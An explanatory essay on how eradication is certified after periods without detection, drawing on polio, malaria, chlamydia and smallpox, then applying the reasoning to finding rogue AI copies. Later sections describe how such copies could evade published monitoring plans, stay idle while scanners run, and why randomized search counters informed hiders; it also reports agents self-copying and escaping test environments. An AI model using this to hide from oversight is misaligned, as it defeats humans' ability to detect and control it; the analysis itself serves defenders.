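# Certifying that a threat is gone when it may be hiding on purpose

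## How a disease is declared eradicated after a period without cases

Certification of eradication is the formal decision that a disease-causing organism no longer circulates in nature. The Global Commission for the Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication makes this decision for polio. It consists of the chairs of six regional commissions, which review evidence from national committees. By 2022 the commissions had certified five of the six World Health Organization regions as free of wild poliovirus, and two of the virus's three types as gone worldwide, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *GCC reviews global certification criteria*. A commission cannot observe absence directly, so it has to decide how long surveillance must continue without a detection before it accepts that the organism is gone. A rule that declares a threat absent after a fixed period without detections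 is a waiting rule. For most of the polio programme's history, that period was three years.

Anyone who has cleared an intruder out of a computer network, or rats off an island, faces the same problem of knowing whether the job is finished. It is harder when the target can notice the search and adapt. Copies of an AI model running outside anyone's control might choose where to hide, when to be active and which traces to leave. Polio is a good example for studying what a waiting rule depends on, because a virus does none of this and epidemiologists have worked out the reasoning for polio in unusual detail.

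### Why no cases does not mean no infections

Poliovirus spreads mostly through people who never learn that they have it. *Global certification of wild poliovirus eradication* (Duintjer Tebbens, Kalkowska and Thompson, 2019) uses averages of about one paralytic case per 200 infections for wild type 1, one per 1,000 for type 3 and one per 2,000 for type 2, among people with no immunity. If each infection is independent, a chain of 200 type 1 infections has a 37% chance of paralysing nobody. For type 2, the chance is about 90%.

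People who have been vaccinated against polio or previously infected can still catch the virus and pass it on with no risk of paralysis, as Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens, Pallansch and colleagues (2015) explain in *Modeling undetected live poliovirus circulation after apparent interruption of transmission*. Vaccination reduces infections, but it also lengthens the gaps between paralytic cases. As the programme nears eradication, a gap of a given length therefore becomes weaker evidence that the virus is gone.

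Polio programmes look for the virus in two ways. First, health workers report children under 15 with sudden limp paralysis, and laboratories test their stool. Most such paralysis has other causes, and programmes use its background rate to check that health workers are still reporting. The second method, environmental surveillance, is to test sewage and open drains for virus, which infected people shed whether or not they fall ill. In Israel in 2013, sewage samples revealed type 1 virus circulating with no clinical cases. Karachi had reported no wild polio cases in 2025 when the commission met that November, yet virus kept turning up in its sewage, most of it genetically linked. The commission took this as a sign of continued transmission within the city, according to its *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission for Certification* (2026).

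### Where the three years came from

Eichner and Dietz (1996), in *Eradication of Poliomyelitis*, set out to measure how strongly a period without cases indicates that the virus is gone. They simulated the virus spreading and dying out by chance in a population of 200,000 people. In a simulation, unlike in the field, the modeller knows whether infections are continuing. They could therefore run the simulation many times, collect every stretch of, say, 24 months in which nobody became paralysed, and count the share of those stretches in which the virus was still circulating.

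After two years without cases, the probability that the virus persisted locally could still be as high as 38%. The case-free period had to exceed three years before one could be 95% certain that the virus had died out. Even after five years, the probability that it persisted was between 0.1% and 1.0%.

Those figures depend on the optimistic assumptions that the 200,000 simulated people mixed evenly, with no isolated communities, and that every case of paralysis was detected. The simulated virus could therefore go undetected only by infecting people without paralysing them. The simulation did not include clinics that failed to report cases or districts that health workers could not enter.

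Accounts differ on whether Eichner and Dietz's paper produced the three-year rule. O'Reilly's 2023 conference talk, *A Framework to Assess Poliovirus Elimination from Clinical and Environmental Surveillance Data*, credits their modelling. The *Report from the Twenty-second Meeting of the Global Commission for Certification* (2022) instead attributes the three years to experience with smallpox, plus an allowance for infections without paralysis. It describes the period as having "little scientific basis" and says modelling supported it only afterwards. The dates support the commission's account, because the Americas, the first region to go through the process, was certified in 1994, two years before the paper appeared. However, a later review, *Characterization of environmental and clinical surveillance inputs to support prospective integrated modeling*, describes the simulations as work done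 to support the deliberations, so the modelling may have had some influence before publication. In either case, smallpox was a weak precedent, because polio spreads silently in a way that smallpox did not.

### What imperfect surveillance does to the figure

In their 2015 paper, Kalkowska and colleagues replaced the imaginary population with models of actual places: northern India, north-west Nigeria, Tajikistan during its 2010 outbreak, and Israel in 2013. Even with perfect reporting of paralysis, the wait needed for 95% confidence ranged from half a year to three years. The wait was among the shortest in Tajikistan, where the outbreak produced many cases close together and prompted a strong vaccination response. Long periods without cases occurred where vaccination kept immunity close to, but not above, the level that stops transmission. Waits were longer when surveillance missed cases.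 Sensitive sewage sampling shortened them, by 26% in the Israeli model. In a sequel on Pakistan and Afghanistan, Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues (2019) again found that surveillance gaps or borderline immunity could lengthen the wait significantly.

An average level of surveillance hides the most important case, a group that surveillance barely reaches. Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues modelled a population of one million in which a tenth of the people were under-vaccinated. They assumed that surveillance detected 95% of paralytic cases in the majority and varied the detection rate in the minority. If the minority had a fifth of its contacts with outsiders, poor surveillance inside the group made little difference, because cases kept spreading to the majority, where they were likely to be detected. If the group was completely isolated and only one in ten of its cases was detected,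 it took almost six years without a detected case to reach 95% confidence that the virus was gone. The researchers plotted no value for an isolated group with no detection at all, since such a system cannot find the virus.

Poliovirus cannot stay hidden indefinitely in a small population because it runs out of people to infect. In the same model, the virus could not last more than five years in a fully isolated, unvaccinated population of 4,000 or fewer, and it had an even chance of lasting that long only in a population of at least 20,000.

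A dispute over polio in small populations shows how easy it is to calculate the wrong probability. Vallejo and colleagues reported in 2017 that a community of 10,000 had a 22% chance of going at least three years between cases, even if every case was detected. Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and Thompson (2018), in *Another look at silent circulation of poliovirus in small populations*, rebuilt the model and ran it many more times. Under one set of conditions, they got between 5% and 6%, where the 2017 estimate was about 13%. They also objected that the 2017 percentages describe how often long gaps occur in simulated outbreaks with cases both before and after the gap. A commission doesn't know whether another case is coming, so it needs the probability that the virus is still circulating.

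### The residual probability

Bayes' rule gives that probability. Let *p* be the probability, before the silence starts, that the virus is present. Let *s* be the detection probability: the chance that surveillance registers the virus in one period, given that it is present. A virus that is present goes unseen for *n* periods in a row with probability (1−*s*)^*n*, as long as each period is an independent chance to find it. If the virus is absent, silence is certain, assuming that laboratories weed out false alarms. The residual probability, meaning the probability that the threat is still present given the silence so far, is then

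**p(1−s)^n / [p(1−s)^n + 1−p]**

In a hypothetical programme, the virus starts with even odds of being present (*p* = 0.5), surveillance has a 10% chance per month of finding it if it is, and 36 months pass without a detection. The probability that a virus that is present would go undetected for that long is 0.9^36, or about 0.0225. The formula gives 0.01126 / 0.51126, a residual probability of about 2.2% that the virus is still present.

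Each period without cases multiplies the odds that the disease is present by (1−*s*). The odds fall quickly if *s* is large and don't change at all if *s* is zero, however long the wait. The table shows the remaining probability that the disease is present for three values of *s*, starting from *p* = 0.5.

| Detection probability per month | After 12 silent months | After 24 | After 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
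| 2% | 44% | 38% | 33% |
| 10% | 22% | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| 19% | 7.4% | 0.6% | 0.05% |

The top and bottom rows use O'Reilly's estimates for Pakistan and Afghanistan. Paralysis surveillance detects an infection only if it causes paralysis, someone reports the case, health workers collect a usable stool sample, and the laboratory finds the virus. The combined probability is about three in 1,000 infections. At national level, the estimated monthly chance of detecting a low level of infection in one district was 2% with paralysis surveillance alone and 19% with sewage sampling added. By the formula, the probability that infection persists falls from 50% to below 5% after about twelve years without a detection using paralysis surveillance alone, or 14 months with sewage sampling added. O'Reilly estimated that better case reporting could raise the 2% to 4% at most, whereas 40 more sewage sites in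 high-risk districts would raise the combined figure from 19% to 37%.

Twelve years is much longer than Eichner and Dietz's three, partly because the calculations treat the virus differently. O'Reilly's detection probability is for a fixed low level of infection, about one person per 100,000 in a single district. In a transmission model, infections either grow and become easier to detect or die out. The simple formula leaves out the chance that infections die out during the period without cases, which biases it toward pessimism, and the chance of reintroduction from elsewhere, which biases it toward optimism. O'Reilly cautions against taking the precise values literally and puts more trust in the comparisons between surveillance options.

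The starting value, *p*, is also a weak point. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 in the illustration increases the residual probability after 36 months from 2.2% to 17%. The surveillance data don't determine *p*. O'Reilly suggests asking experts for it, which is reasonable but means the final figure depends partly on a judgement made before the waiting began.

### Two silences that ended

Wild type 3 poliovirus resurfaced in Sudan and Chad in 2004 after no cases were reported from 1997 to 2003. If time were the only criterion, the area would have met the three-year requirement twice over. But the rule has also always required surveillance good enough for an absence of reported cases to be evidence that the virus is gone. Kalkowska and colleagues observe in their 2018 paper that every documented instance of prolonged undetected circulation occurred where surveillance probably had gaps.

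Nigeria is the better documented case. For 23 months, from August 2014 to June 2016, neither paralysis surveillance nor sewage sampling found wild type 1 anywhere in the country, and many people hoped that Africa was clear. In July 2016 the virus turned up in paralysed children in Borno, a north-eastern state where conflict had kept vaccinators and surveillance staff out of some areas for years. Its nearest known relative had last appeared in Borno in 2013. This suggested that the virus had been spreading undetected in the state rather than being imported, which is why some accounts put the gap in detection at nearly three years instead of two.

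Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, went back to see how much confidence those 23 months had justified. They estimated detection probabilities month by month for each of Nigeria's 774 local government areas, combined them into a national figure of 5% to 9% a month, and updated from a 50% prior using a version of the formula that allows for a small risk of reintroduction. By July 2016 the probability that Nigeria was free of the virus stood at 85%, with an uncertainty range of 77% to 90%. (Putting a constant 7% into the simple formula gives nearly the same answer, a residual probability of 16%.)

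The virus was therefore still present when the method gave an 85% probability that it was gone. That doesn't refute the calculation, because a probability of 85% should be wrong about one time in seven, and a commission insisting on 95% would have kept waiting. For the second period without cases, from 2016 to Africa's certification in August 2020, the same method reached 98%, and no wild type 1 poliovirus native to Nigeria had reappeared by the time of the study. The researchers treat the two results as a validation, but it is a weak one, because two outcomes in one country can hardly show whether the probabilities are well calibrated, and the researchers knew both outcomes in advance. They also report that a looser definition of "present", one infection per 10,000 people instead of one per 100,000, would have given high confidence that the virus was gone by the middle of 2015, a year before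 it reappeared.

An earlier model of Nigeria, described by Nightingale and colleagues, performed worse. Using data up to March 2015, it gave an 84% probability that type 1 poliovirus was gone, and a probability above 99% that a case would appear by the end of 2015 if it was not. The virus was still present, but no case appeared until July 2016. The model allowed for weak surveillance only by halving the assumed ratio of paralytic cases to infections everywhere.

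Applying the same discount everywhere misses what happened in Borno. During the period without reported cases, reported rates of paralysis from other causes stayed well above the target in the great majority of Nigeria's local government areas, so surveillance looked adequate by the usual indicator. The gaps were concentrated in places that health workers could not reach in any month. The assumption of independent chances fails there, because a community missed in March due to fighting is likely to be missed in April for the same reason. If, in the earlier illustration, there is a 10% chance that the virus, if still present, is entirely in such places, the residual probability after 36 months is about 11% instead of 2.2%, and further waiting cannot bring it below 9%.

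Something similar happened in Pakistan over a shorter period. Some of its core reservoirs, the areas where the virus has persisted longest, went nearly 13 months without a detection before the resurgence of 2024, according to the *Summary Report from the Twenty-sixth Meeting of the Global Commission for Certification* (2025). Wild polio cases in Pakistan and Afghanistan rose from 12 in 2023 to 73 by late November 2024.

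### The criteria in force in 2026

The fixed three-year period is no longer the rule. In June 2022 the commission recommended replacing it with a flexible period of "not less than two years", on the advice of an expert group that had drawn on three independent modelling teams. The length depends on the quality of surveillance in the endemic countries, the risk in groups that surveillance reaches poorly or not at all, and genetic analysis of the last chains of transmission. The expert group wanted surveillance reviewed roughly every six months until confidence was high. In the formula, *n* now depends on *s*, including its value in places where it might be close to zero.

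The two-year minimum still appears to apply. In November 2025 the commission judged it "highly unlikely" that transmission would stop by the end of 2026, and said that even if it did, certification could not come before 2029, which fits a two-year wait plus some time for review. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Vaccines are bringing us closer to the eradication of polio* (2026) reports 41 recorded wild polio cases worldwide in 2025, down from 99 the year before.

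The commission also plans guidance for regions that already hold certificates. They will have to supply data showing that they "would have detected WPV1 circulation, had that occurred" (WPV1 is wild poliovirus type 1). These data would be evidence about *s*, and events in Afghanistan show why such evidence matters. From 12 October 2025 a border closure stopped the country from sending stool and sewage samples to the laboratory in Islamabad, and a large backlog built up. Because those samples were untested, the lack of positive results from them was not evidence that the virus was absent.

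Certification allows countries to stop using the oral polio vaccine, which contains live virus and in rare cases causes polio itself. Waiting too long to certify means more of those cases and more spending on vaccination. But if the certificate were wrong and countries stopped the oral vaccine while wild virus was still circulating somewhere, the virus could return to a population losing its immunity and become very hard to control.

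### Rogue AI copies

A rogue AI copy is a stored or running instance of an AI model that no responsible party controls. A model is a large file of numbers plus the software that runs it, so anyone with the file and suitable hardware can make another copy. Researchers have shown in controlled tests that AI agents can do the copying themselves. In 2026, agents also broke out of developers' test environments and reached outside systems. Neither amounts to a self-sustaining population, which would have to secure its own computing power and replace the copies that people shut down. As of early October 2026, no one has publicly confirmed that such a population exists.

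How reassuring a period without cases is depends on how likely someone was to notice a case. Epidemiologists can estimate that likelihood for polio from past sewage samples, because an infected child sheds virus into the sewers whether or not anyone is testing them. If a threat can learn where people are looking, the detection rate in past searches may be a poor guide to whether the next search would find it.

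## The difference between being missed and hiding

The calculation of a residual probability depends on three assumptions about how the target behaves.

One assumption is that the target behaves the same way however people search for it, even though more searching raises the probability of detection. O'Reilly's estimate of the benefit of extra sewage surveillance sites in Pakistan and Afghanistan relies on this assumption. If the virus could avoid districts with new sites, those sites might add nothing.

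Another assumption is that misses in different periods are nearly independent. That assumption failed in Borno, even though the virus there was not avoiding health workers.

The calculation also assumes that the time of reappearance is unrelated to the search schedule. Poliovirus may resurface after 23 months or after 40, but the date of a commission's meeting doesn't affect when. If a target instead stays completely inactive until the searching stops, 36 months of searching will pass without a detection whether the target is present or absent, so those months are no evidence either way.

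Strategic concealment means that a threat chooses its behaviour to avoid being found, based on what it believes about the surveillance. It can break all three assumptions. A rogue AI copy might avoid the networks that defenders monitor, keep avoiding them every month for the same reason, and become active once the monitoring ended. A hundred copies might be hardly easier to find than one, because identical copies with the same information are likely to make the same choices. If defenders instead had an independent 5% chance of detecting each of the 100 copies in a given month, they would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one.

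### Four kinds of silence and a test to separate them

In passive nondetection, surveillance misses a threat for reasons that do not depend on the surveillance plan, such as mild cases or districts that nobody can enter. In evolved evasion, a threat becomes harder to detect, without foresight, because testing and treatment have removed its detectable variants. People can also conceal a threat that cannot hide itself, as when officials suppress reports of a disease. In strategic concealment, the threat hides itself.

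A target that has been missed is easy to confuse with one that is hiding, because both leave the same empty record. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether the target would change its behaviour, and how soon, if the surveillance plan changed and the target learned of it.

| Kind of silence | Would behaviour change? | How soon? |
|---|---|---|
| Passive nondetection | No | Never |
| Evolved evasion | No individual changes, but the mix of variants shifts | Years, over many generations |
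| Concealment by people | The pathogen does not change, but the people who control the evidence do | Days or weeks |
| Strategic concealment | Yes | As soon as the target learns of the plan, possibly before the plan starts |

The speed of the response determines how long an estimate of the detection probability stays usable. With passive nondetection, last year's estimate still holds if conditions haven't changed. With evolved evasion, someone has to recheck it every few years. If people are concealing the threat, the estimate can become wrong within days of an announcement, and under strategic concealment it might never have been right.

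### Malaria parasites without the target gene

The most common rapid tests for falciparum malaria use antibodies to detect HRP2, a protein that the parasite releases into the blood. Parasites that have lost the *hrp2* gene, which encodes this protein, can cause malaria without triggering a positive test. Gamboa, Ho and colleagues (2010) first documented such parasites in patients in *A Large Proportion of P. falciparum Isolates in the Amazon Region*. Eight of nine blood samples from Iquitos, Peru, contained parasites under the microscope but gave negative or weak results on the rapid tests. The researchers then checked 148 stored samples from across the Peruvian Amazon. Of these, 61 (41%) lacked *hrp2*, and 32 (22%) also lacked *hrp3*, the gene for a similar protein that the tests sometimes detect.

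Repeating the same test does little to detect infections that lack the gene. Suppose a rapid test randomly misses 5% of infections that produce the proteins. If all infections produced them, two tests on each patient would miss just 0.25%. But if 22% of infections produce neither protein, two tests would still miss about 22% of the total, and so would ten tests. Adding a microscope examination that independently misses 10% of infections to a single rapid test would reduce the share missed to about 2.6%, because microscopy does not depend on the gene.

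The Peruvian deletions look like passive nondetection, since the parasites without the gene would probably have been just as common if nobody had invented the test. When Gamboa and colleagues published their results, Peru was still preparing to introduce rapid tests into its control programme, so testing could have done little to favour these parasites.

In the Horn of Africa, the loss of the same gene looks like evolved evasion. A patient who tests positive receives drugs that kill the parasites, while a patient with a false negative may go untreated and keep infecting mosquitoes. The more a country relies on the test, the greater the advantage for parasites without the gene. *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* (2021) reports a survey of 12,572 people along Ethiopia's borders with Eritrea, Sudan and South Sudan. The researchers estimated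 that HRP2 tests would miss 9.7% of falciparum cases because of *hrp2* deletions. They also found that one such deletion had recently spread through every region they sampled, which they attributed to strong selection by testing and treatment.

Parasites without these genes were already circulating in Ethiopia in 2009, before rapid tests were in wide use, according to *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* (2025). This is compatible with the selection account, since testing only had to make an existing deletion more common after the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a policy of testing before treating in 2010. The parasite population took around a decade to respond, and no parasite had to detect the policy change.

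Berhane, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum*, warned about parasites lacking HRP2 in Eritrea. The country switched to other tests, and two years later Mihreteab, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Epidemiology of mutant Plasmodium falciparum parasites lacking histidine-rich protein 2/3 genes*, were still studying the mutant parasites there. Switching tests removes the advantage of being undetectable, but the variants that gained from it do not disappear at once. *Public health round-up* reported that in May 2021 WHO's malaria advisers urged countries to monitor for these gene deletions and change tests where necessary. By then manufacturers had sold 2.7 billion rapid tests in ten years, most of them designed to detect HRP2 and intended for sub-Saharan Africa.

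### A fall in chlamydia cases that was not real

In 2006 the Swedish county of Halland recorded an unexpected 25% fall in chlamydia. Two researchers there, Ripa and Nilsson, retested specimens with a second laboratory test that detects a different piece of the bacterium's DNA. *Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology* reports that 13% of the samples were positive only on that test. The bacteria in those samples had lost 377 DNA letters, which contained the target of two widely used commercial tests, made by Abbott and Roche.

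Patients with false negatives went untreated and passed the infection on, so the variant spread more easily than strains that the tests could detect. The later paper *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test* reports that the variant made up as much as 64% of cases in some areas by the time it was discovered. Researchers estimated that it had emerged between 2000 and 2002. Herrmann, Törner and colleagues (2008), in *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden*, found it across the country regardless of which testing system was in use. Once it was common, it evidently spread beyond the places where escaping detection had given it an advantage.

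Halland's figures show how a waiting rule can mislead. Recorded cases fall when a threat evolves to evade detection, just as they do when control succeeds. If Ripa and Nilsson had assumed the decline was real, each further month of low numbers would have seemed to confirm it.

Abbott's redesigned test of 2008 looks for a second DNA sequence as well as the original, so a variant would have to lose or alter both to escape it. But fixing one weakness does not rule out others, and in 2019 another variant, first found in Finland, escaped a different manufacturer's test. In *Finnish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis escaping detection*, Unemo, Hansen and colleagues (2019) identified it in two of 158 chlamydia cases in the Swedish county of Örebro. Again, a test with a different target detected the variant that the usual test had missed.

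### Hidden smallpox cases in Somalia

By August 1976 WHO believed that smallpox survived only in Ethiopia, where the last known patient fell ill on 9 August. Seven weeks passed without a reported case anywhere in the world. On 27 September, a laboratory in Atlanta found poxvirus in two specimens from Mogadishu, the capital of Somalia. *Somalia and Djibouti*, a chapter of WHO's history of smallpox eradication, reports that smallpox was already established in Somalia, and that both the Somali programme staff and WHO's smallpox adviser in the country knew it. The staff had hoped to contain the outbreaks without publicity, to spare Somalia the stigma of being the last infected country.

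Concealment continued after the first cases became public. The Mogadishu hospital put smallpox patients in two areas and officially reported the cases from only one. The official total for 1976 was 34 patients, but an unofficial register that became available only in 1978 showed more than 500. The first five patients had said they caught the disease in Ethiopia, but a six-month search there with 150 workers and several aircraft found nothing.

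Officials in Somalia responded to WHO's plans in about two weeks, which the virus could not do. On 30 August Donald Henderson, who led WHO's smallpox unit, wrote that the organisation might soon announce the world's last case. On 14 September staff in Mogadishu took the two specimens. The WHO history attributes that decision partly to Henderson's letter, along with the first cases in the capital and the arrival of an adviser from the Ethiopian programme, who gave Somali officials reason to believe that Ethiopia might really be free of smallpox. If WHO had announced the last case and more had then been found in Somalia, the embarrassment would have been worse. When smallpox reappeared in the records therefore depended on the certification schedule. In this case the schedule led officials to disclose cases sooner, but officials who expected to benefit from a certificate could have had a reason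 to delay disclosure.

Patients also hid from the search teams. In Somalia, people with smallpox were isolated in camps, sometimes 100 kilometres from home, so families kept quiet about cases. In some areas nomads fled from teams that offered vaccination, and the programme there began vaccinating only where it found an outbreak. It also began isolating many nomadic patients in thorn enclosures near their own encampments and paying them to stay there. Abdul Gadir El Sid, a WHO consultant, arrived in a village where everyone denied any recent cases. He deliberately drove his vehicle into deep mud, and the crowd that came to help included four people with active smallpox.

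Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook, was the last person to catch smallpox naturally. By 29 October 1977 he suspected he had it, but he did not report himself because he was afraid of the isolation camp. A nurse reported him the next day.

### How rewards and outside evidence exposed the concealment

WHO staff had reasons to doubt Somalia's reports before September 1976. The country had acknowledged 38 imported cases since 1972 but only one instance of further spread. Of 30 cases with recorded dates, Somalia claimed to have detected 20 within three days of the rash appearing, when even experienced clinicians have trouble recognising smallpox. WHO learned of some cases through embassies in Mogadishu before the government reported them. WHO's smallpox unit was sceptical but busy elsewhere, and it did not send anyone to investigate.

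More evidence came from Kenya, where health workers in January 1977 found an outbreak that began with a young man returning from a religious school in Mogadishu. At a meeting that March, with no new case reported for over two months, the Sudanese delegate A. I. Idris pointed out that nobody had found a link between the Kenyan outbreak and the last known cases in Mogadishu. He inferred that there must have been other undetected cases. A search soon showed that he was right, and Somalia eventually recorded 3,229 cases in 947 outbreaks during 1977.

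During the Mogadishu outbreak, WHO proposed a reward for reporting cases, but the Somali authorities did not accept the idea until early 1977, when they offered 200 shillings (about US$32). *Digitization of Historical Data from Somalia's Last Smallpox Outbreaks 1976-1977* (Khan, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that the money went both to the first informant and to the health worker who verified the case, and that the scheme worked less well among highly mobile nomads. In many areas, however, reports prompted by the reward revealed two-thirds of outbreaks. A case stays secret only if everyone who knows about it keeps quiet, and a reward gives each of them a reason to report it.

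Programmes against guinea worm, a parasite that people catch from drinking water, have used rewards in the same way and have raised them as cases became rare. South Sudan increased its reward to about US$400 in January 2018, after 13 months without a case, according to *Dracunculiasis Eradication*. Ethiopia raised its reward to US$360 the same year. But a 2017 survey described in *Progress Toward Global Eradication of Dracunculiasis* found that 83% of people in Ethiopia's areas of active surveillance knew of the reward, compared with 22% in the region of Oromia, where an absence of claims would have been much weaker evidence that the disease was gone. Rewards might also help find rogue AI copies, but only if somebody, such as an employee at a hosting company, knows where one is running.

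Eradication programmes have dealt with evasion before. Like Somalia, Iran and Iraq suppressed reports of smallpox, and as a result WHO wrongly listed Iran from 1970 to 1972 and Iraq from 1971 to 1972 as free of endemic smallpox, according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*. A second source of evidence that did not share the weakness of the first usually exposed the evasion. For malaria parasites it was a microscope, for chlamydia a different DNA target, and for smallpox foreign health workers and paid informants. It is hard to say how reliable this remedy is, because a threat that escaped every available test would not be among the known cases.

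### Whether an AI system needs intentions to hide

One might object that describing AI systems as hiding assumes too much about them. Deceiving someone usually involves wanting something and having beliefs about what the other person knows, and it is disputed whether AI systems have wants or beliefs in that sense. If they don't, perhaps a search that fails to find them has simply missed them.

The statistics require only that the target's behaviour varies with the surveillance, or with information about it, so they do not depend on settling that dispute over what is going on inside the system. Suppose that defenders have a 10% monthly chance of detecting a rogue copy that has no information about their searches, but only a 2% chance if it does. Starting from even odds that a copy exists, 36 months without a detection leave a 2.2% probability that an uninformed copy remains, but a 33% probability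 for an informed one. A certifier who measured the 10% rate on uninformed copies and applied it to informed ones would be far too confident that the threat was gone.

Even a very simple program with no mind could cause this error. A single instruction to stay idle whenever a particular scanner is running would make its behaviour depend on surveillance. Smallpox virus had no intentions either, but the number of cases WHO heard about still depended on what WHO was planning to do.

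The objection has some force when defenders change their methods. A program that recognises one scanner will probably not react to a new one, but a system that can plan might work out how to avoid it. Defenders therefore need to know how flexibly a system responds, which they can study through its behaviour. A developer could give only some copies of a model information about the monitoring, then compare how often the monitoring detects each group. The results might not hold for a stolen copy that someone had since retrained or connected to different tools, so this kind of experiment is better at revealing a danger than ruling one out.

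### What foresight adds to selection

A population evolves to evade a test only if detection gets some of its members killed. Suppose one parasite in 1,000 lacks the gene that a test detects, and that testing and treatment reduce the spread of all the others by 10% per generation. The odds that a parasite lacks the gene then grow by a factor of 1/0.9 each generation, so such parasites make up half the population after about 66 generations, or five and a half years at one generation a month. If no parasite lacked the gene to begin with, this process could not start until a suitable mutation occurred.

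During those years, the test would still find many infections, and laboratories could compare its results with those of other methods. Surveillance would start out effective and get worse, which gives people a chance to notice. They might not notice for some time, as in Sweden, but they would keep detecting cases, from which they could estimate the detection probability.

A model with foresight can start evading detection before any copy has been caught. If it could read a published description of the surveillance and plan around it, its copies could avoid the monitored places from the first day. Defenders would then have no early period of successful detection to learn from. They might catch a few copies that were badly informed or poor at planning, but a detection probability estimated from those would be too high for the more careful copies.

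Selection could also act on rogue AI copies that have no foresight. If copies differed in their settings or in the machines they ran on, and defenders deleted the ones they found, the survivors would tend to be those the search was worst at finding. Keeping the surveillance plan secret makes deliberate hiding harder, because a copy cannot plan around a search it does not know about, but secrecy does nothing against selection, which does not depend on what the copies know.

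## Choosing where to hide, and why random search helps

In the polio calculations, the residual probability falls toward zero as months pass without a detection, because a virus that is still present could be detected in any month. A threat that hides well enough might never be detected, and defenders usually cannot tell in advance whether they face one, so the calculation has to allow for that possibility.

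### A limit that waiting cannot remove

Suppose that if a threat is present, there is a probability *h* that it is a perfect hider, meaning that the surveillance has no chance of finding it. Otherwise it is an ordinary threat, which the surveillance finds with probability *s* each month. A perfect hider stays undetected for *n* months with certainty, and an ordinary threat does so with probability (1−*s*)^*n*. The overall chance of *n* silent months, given that a threat is present, is

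**h + (1−h)(1−s)^n**

This expression replaces (1−*s*)^*n* in the formula for the residual probability. As the months pass, the second term shrinks toward zero and the first stays the same. The residual probability therefore cannot fall below

**ph / (ph + 1−p)**

In the earlier illustration, with even odds at the start and a 10% monthly chance of detection, 36 silent months reduced the probability that the threat was still present to 2.2%. If there is a 20% chance that the threat would be a perfect hider, the same 36 months reduce the probability only to about 18%, and no amount of further silence would bring it below 16.7%.

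| Chance that a threat would be a perfect hider (*h*) | Residual probability after 36 silent months | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% | 0% |
| 1% | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 17.9% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 33.8% | 33.3% |

A certifier who starts from even odds and wants 95% confidence can never reach it if *h* is above about 5.3%.

The unreachable communities in Borno created the same kind of limit, but officials could in principle list the places health workers had not entered and estimate how many people lived there. When a threat picks its own hiding place, *h* is a judgement about what the adversary knows and can do.

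Silence cannot settle that judgement. In the example, the starting chance is 10% for a perfect hider and 50% for no threat, which makes the odds 1 to 5. Both possibilities produce the same silence, so the odds stay the same however many months pass. They equal a probability of 16.7%, which is the lower limit. If one analyst believes that *h* is 2% and another that it is 30%, the first will end up near a residual probability of 2% and the second near 23%, however long they wait. Changing either analyst's mind would take other evidence, such as tests of how well the model evades searches, or records of how much it could have learned about this search.

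Even if no hider is perfect, a very good one causes nearly the same trouble. Suppose the skilled hiders in the example face a 1% chance of detection each month instead of zero. The residual probability is then about 14% after 36 months and takes 133 months, or about eleven years, to fall below 5%.

### A published plan and an informed hider

A hider may need no skill beyond knowing where defenders look. Suppose there are 100 possible sites, a search of a site always finds a threat that is there, and the defenders publish a plan to search the same 90 sites every month. A threat that landed somewhere at random has a 10% chance of being in one of the ten unsearched sites, but a hider who has read the plan will always be in one of them. The searches therefore never find the informed hider, and if the probability of its presence was 50% at the start, it is still 50% after 36 months of finding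 nothing.

Suppose that the defenders search only ten sites a month but choose them by a new random draw each month. Whichever site the hider picks has a 10% chance of being drawn. Knowing the number of sites, the method and the result of every earlier draw does not help the hider, as long as it cannot see the next draw. The probability of surviving 36 draws is 0.9^36, so the residual probability returns to 2.2%. These defenders learn far more about an informed hider than those who keep returning to the same 90 sites, with a ninth of the effort.

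The table compares the two plans with a third, in which defenders search all 100 sites in a published order, ten a month. It gives the residual probability after 36 silent months, starting from even odds. The randomly placed threat stays where it landed, while the informed hider can move between searches.

| Search plan | Threat placed at random | Hider who knows the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The same 90 sites every month | 9.1% | 50% |
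| Ten sites a month in a published rotation | 0% | 50% |
| Ten sites a month, drawn at random | 2.2% | 2.2% |

Random search is less reliable than the rotation when the target is not reacting. The rotation is certain to find a stationary threat within ten months, whereas random draws have a 35% chance of missing it in that time because they return to some sites before visiting others. The rotation fails against a hider who can move to a site that defenders have just searched and stay there safely until the next round.

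### The hide-and-seek game

Game theorists call this problem the hide-and-seek game. In *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection*, Bahamondes and Dahan (2023) trace it to John von Neumann in 1953. In his version, the hider picks a cell in a square grid while the seeker picks a row or a column. If the seeker picks a row at random on a ten-by-ten grid, every cell has the same 10% chance of being in it.

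If the seeker can search *k* of *N* sites and picks them at random, each site has a *k*/*N* chance of being searched, so the hider cannot lower the risk by choosing one site over another. A hider who picks a site at random likewise keeps the risk at *k*/*N*, whichever *k* sites the seeker searches. Since each side can guarantee *k*/*N*, neither can count on doing better against a competent opponent.

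Random search lets defenders set the detection probability used in certification by choosing how many sites to draw, so they don't have to estimate it from past searches. Drawing a new random sample each month also makes the misses in different months independent, even if the hider never moves.

An even draw is no longer the best one if some sites are harder to search than others. *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games (2017)* describes Gal and Casas's predator-prey version, in which a searcher who reaches the right place captures the hider with a probability that depends on the place. Suppose a search always succeeds at 90 of the 100 sites but works only one time in five at the other ten. A hider facing an even draw of ten sites a month will choose a difficult site, where its monthly risk of being found is only 2%. After 36 months without a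 detection, the residual probability is still 33%.

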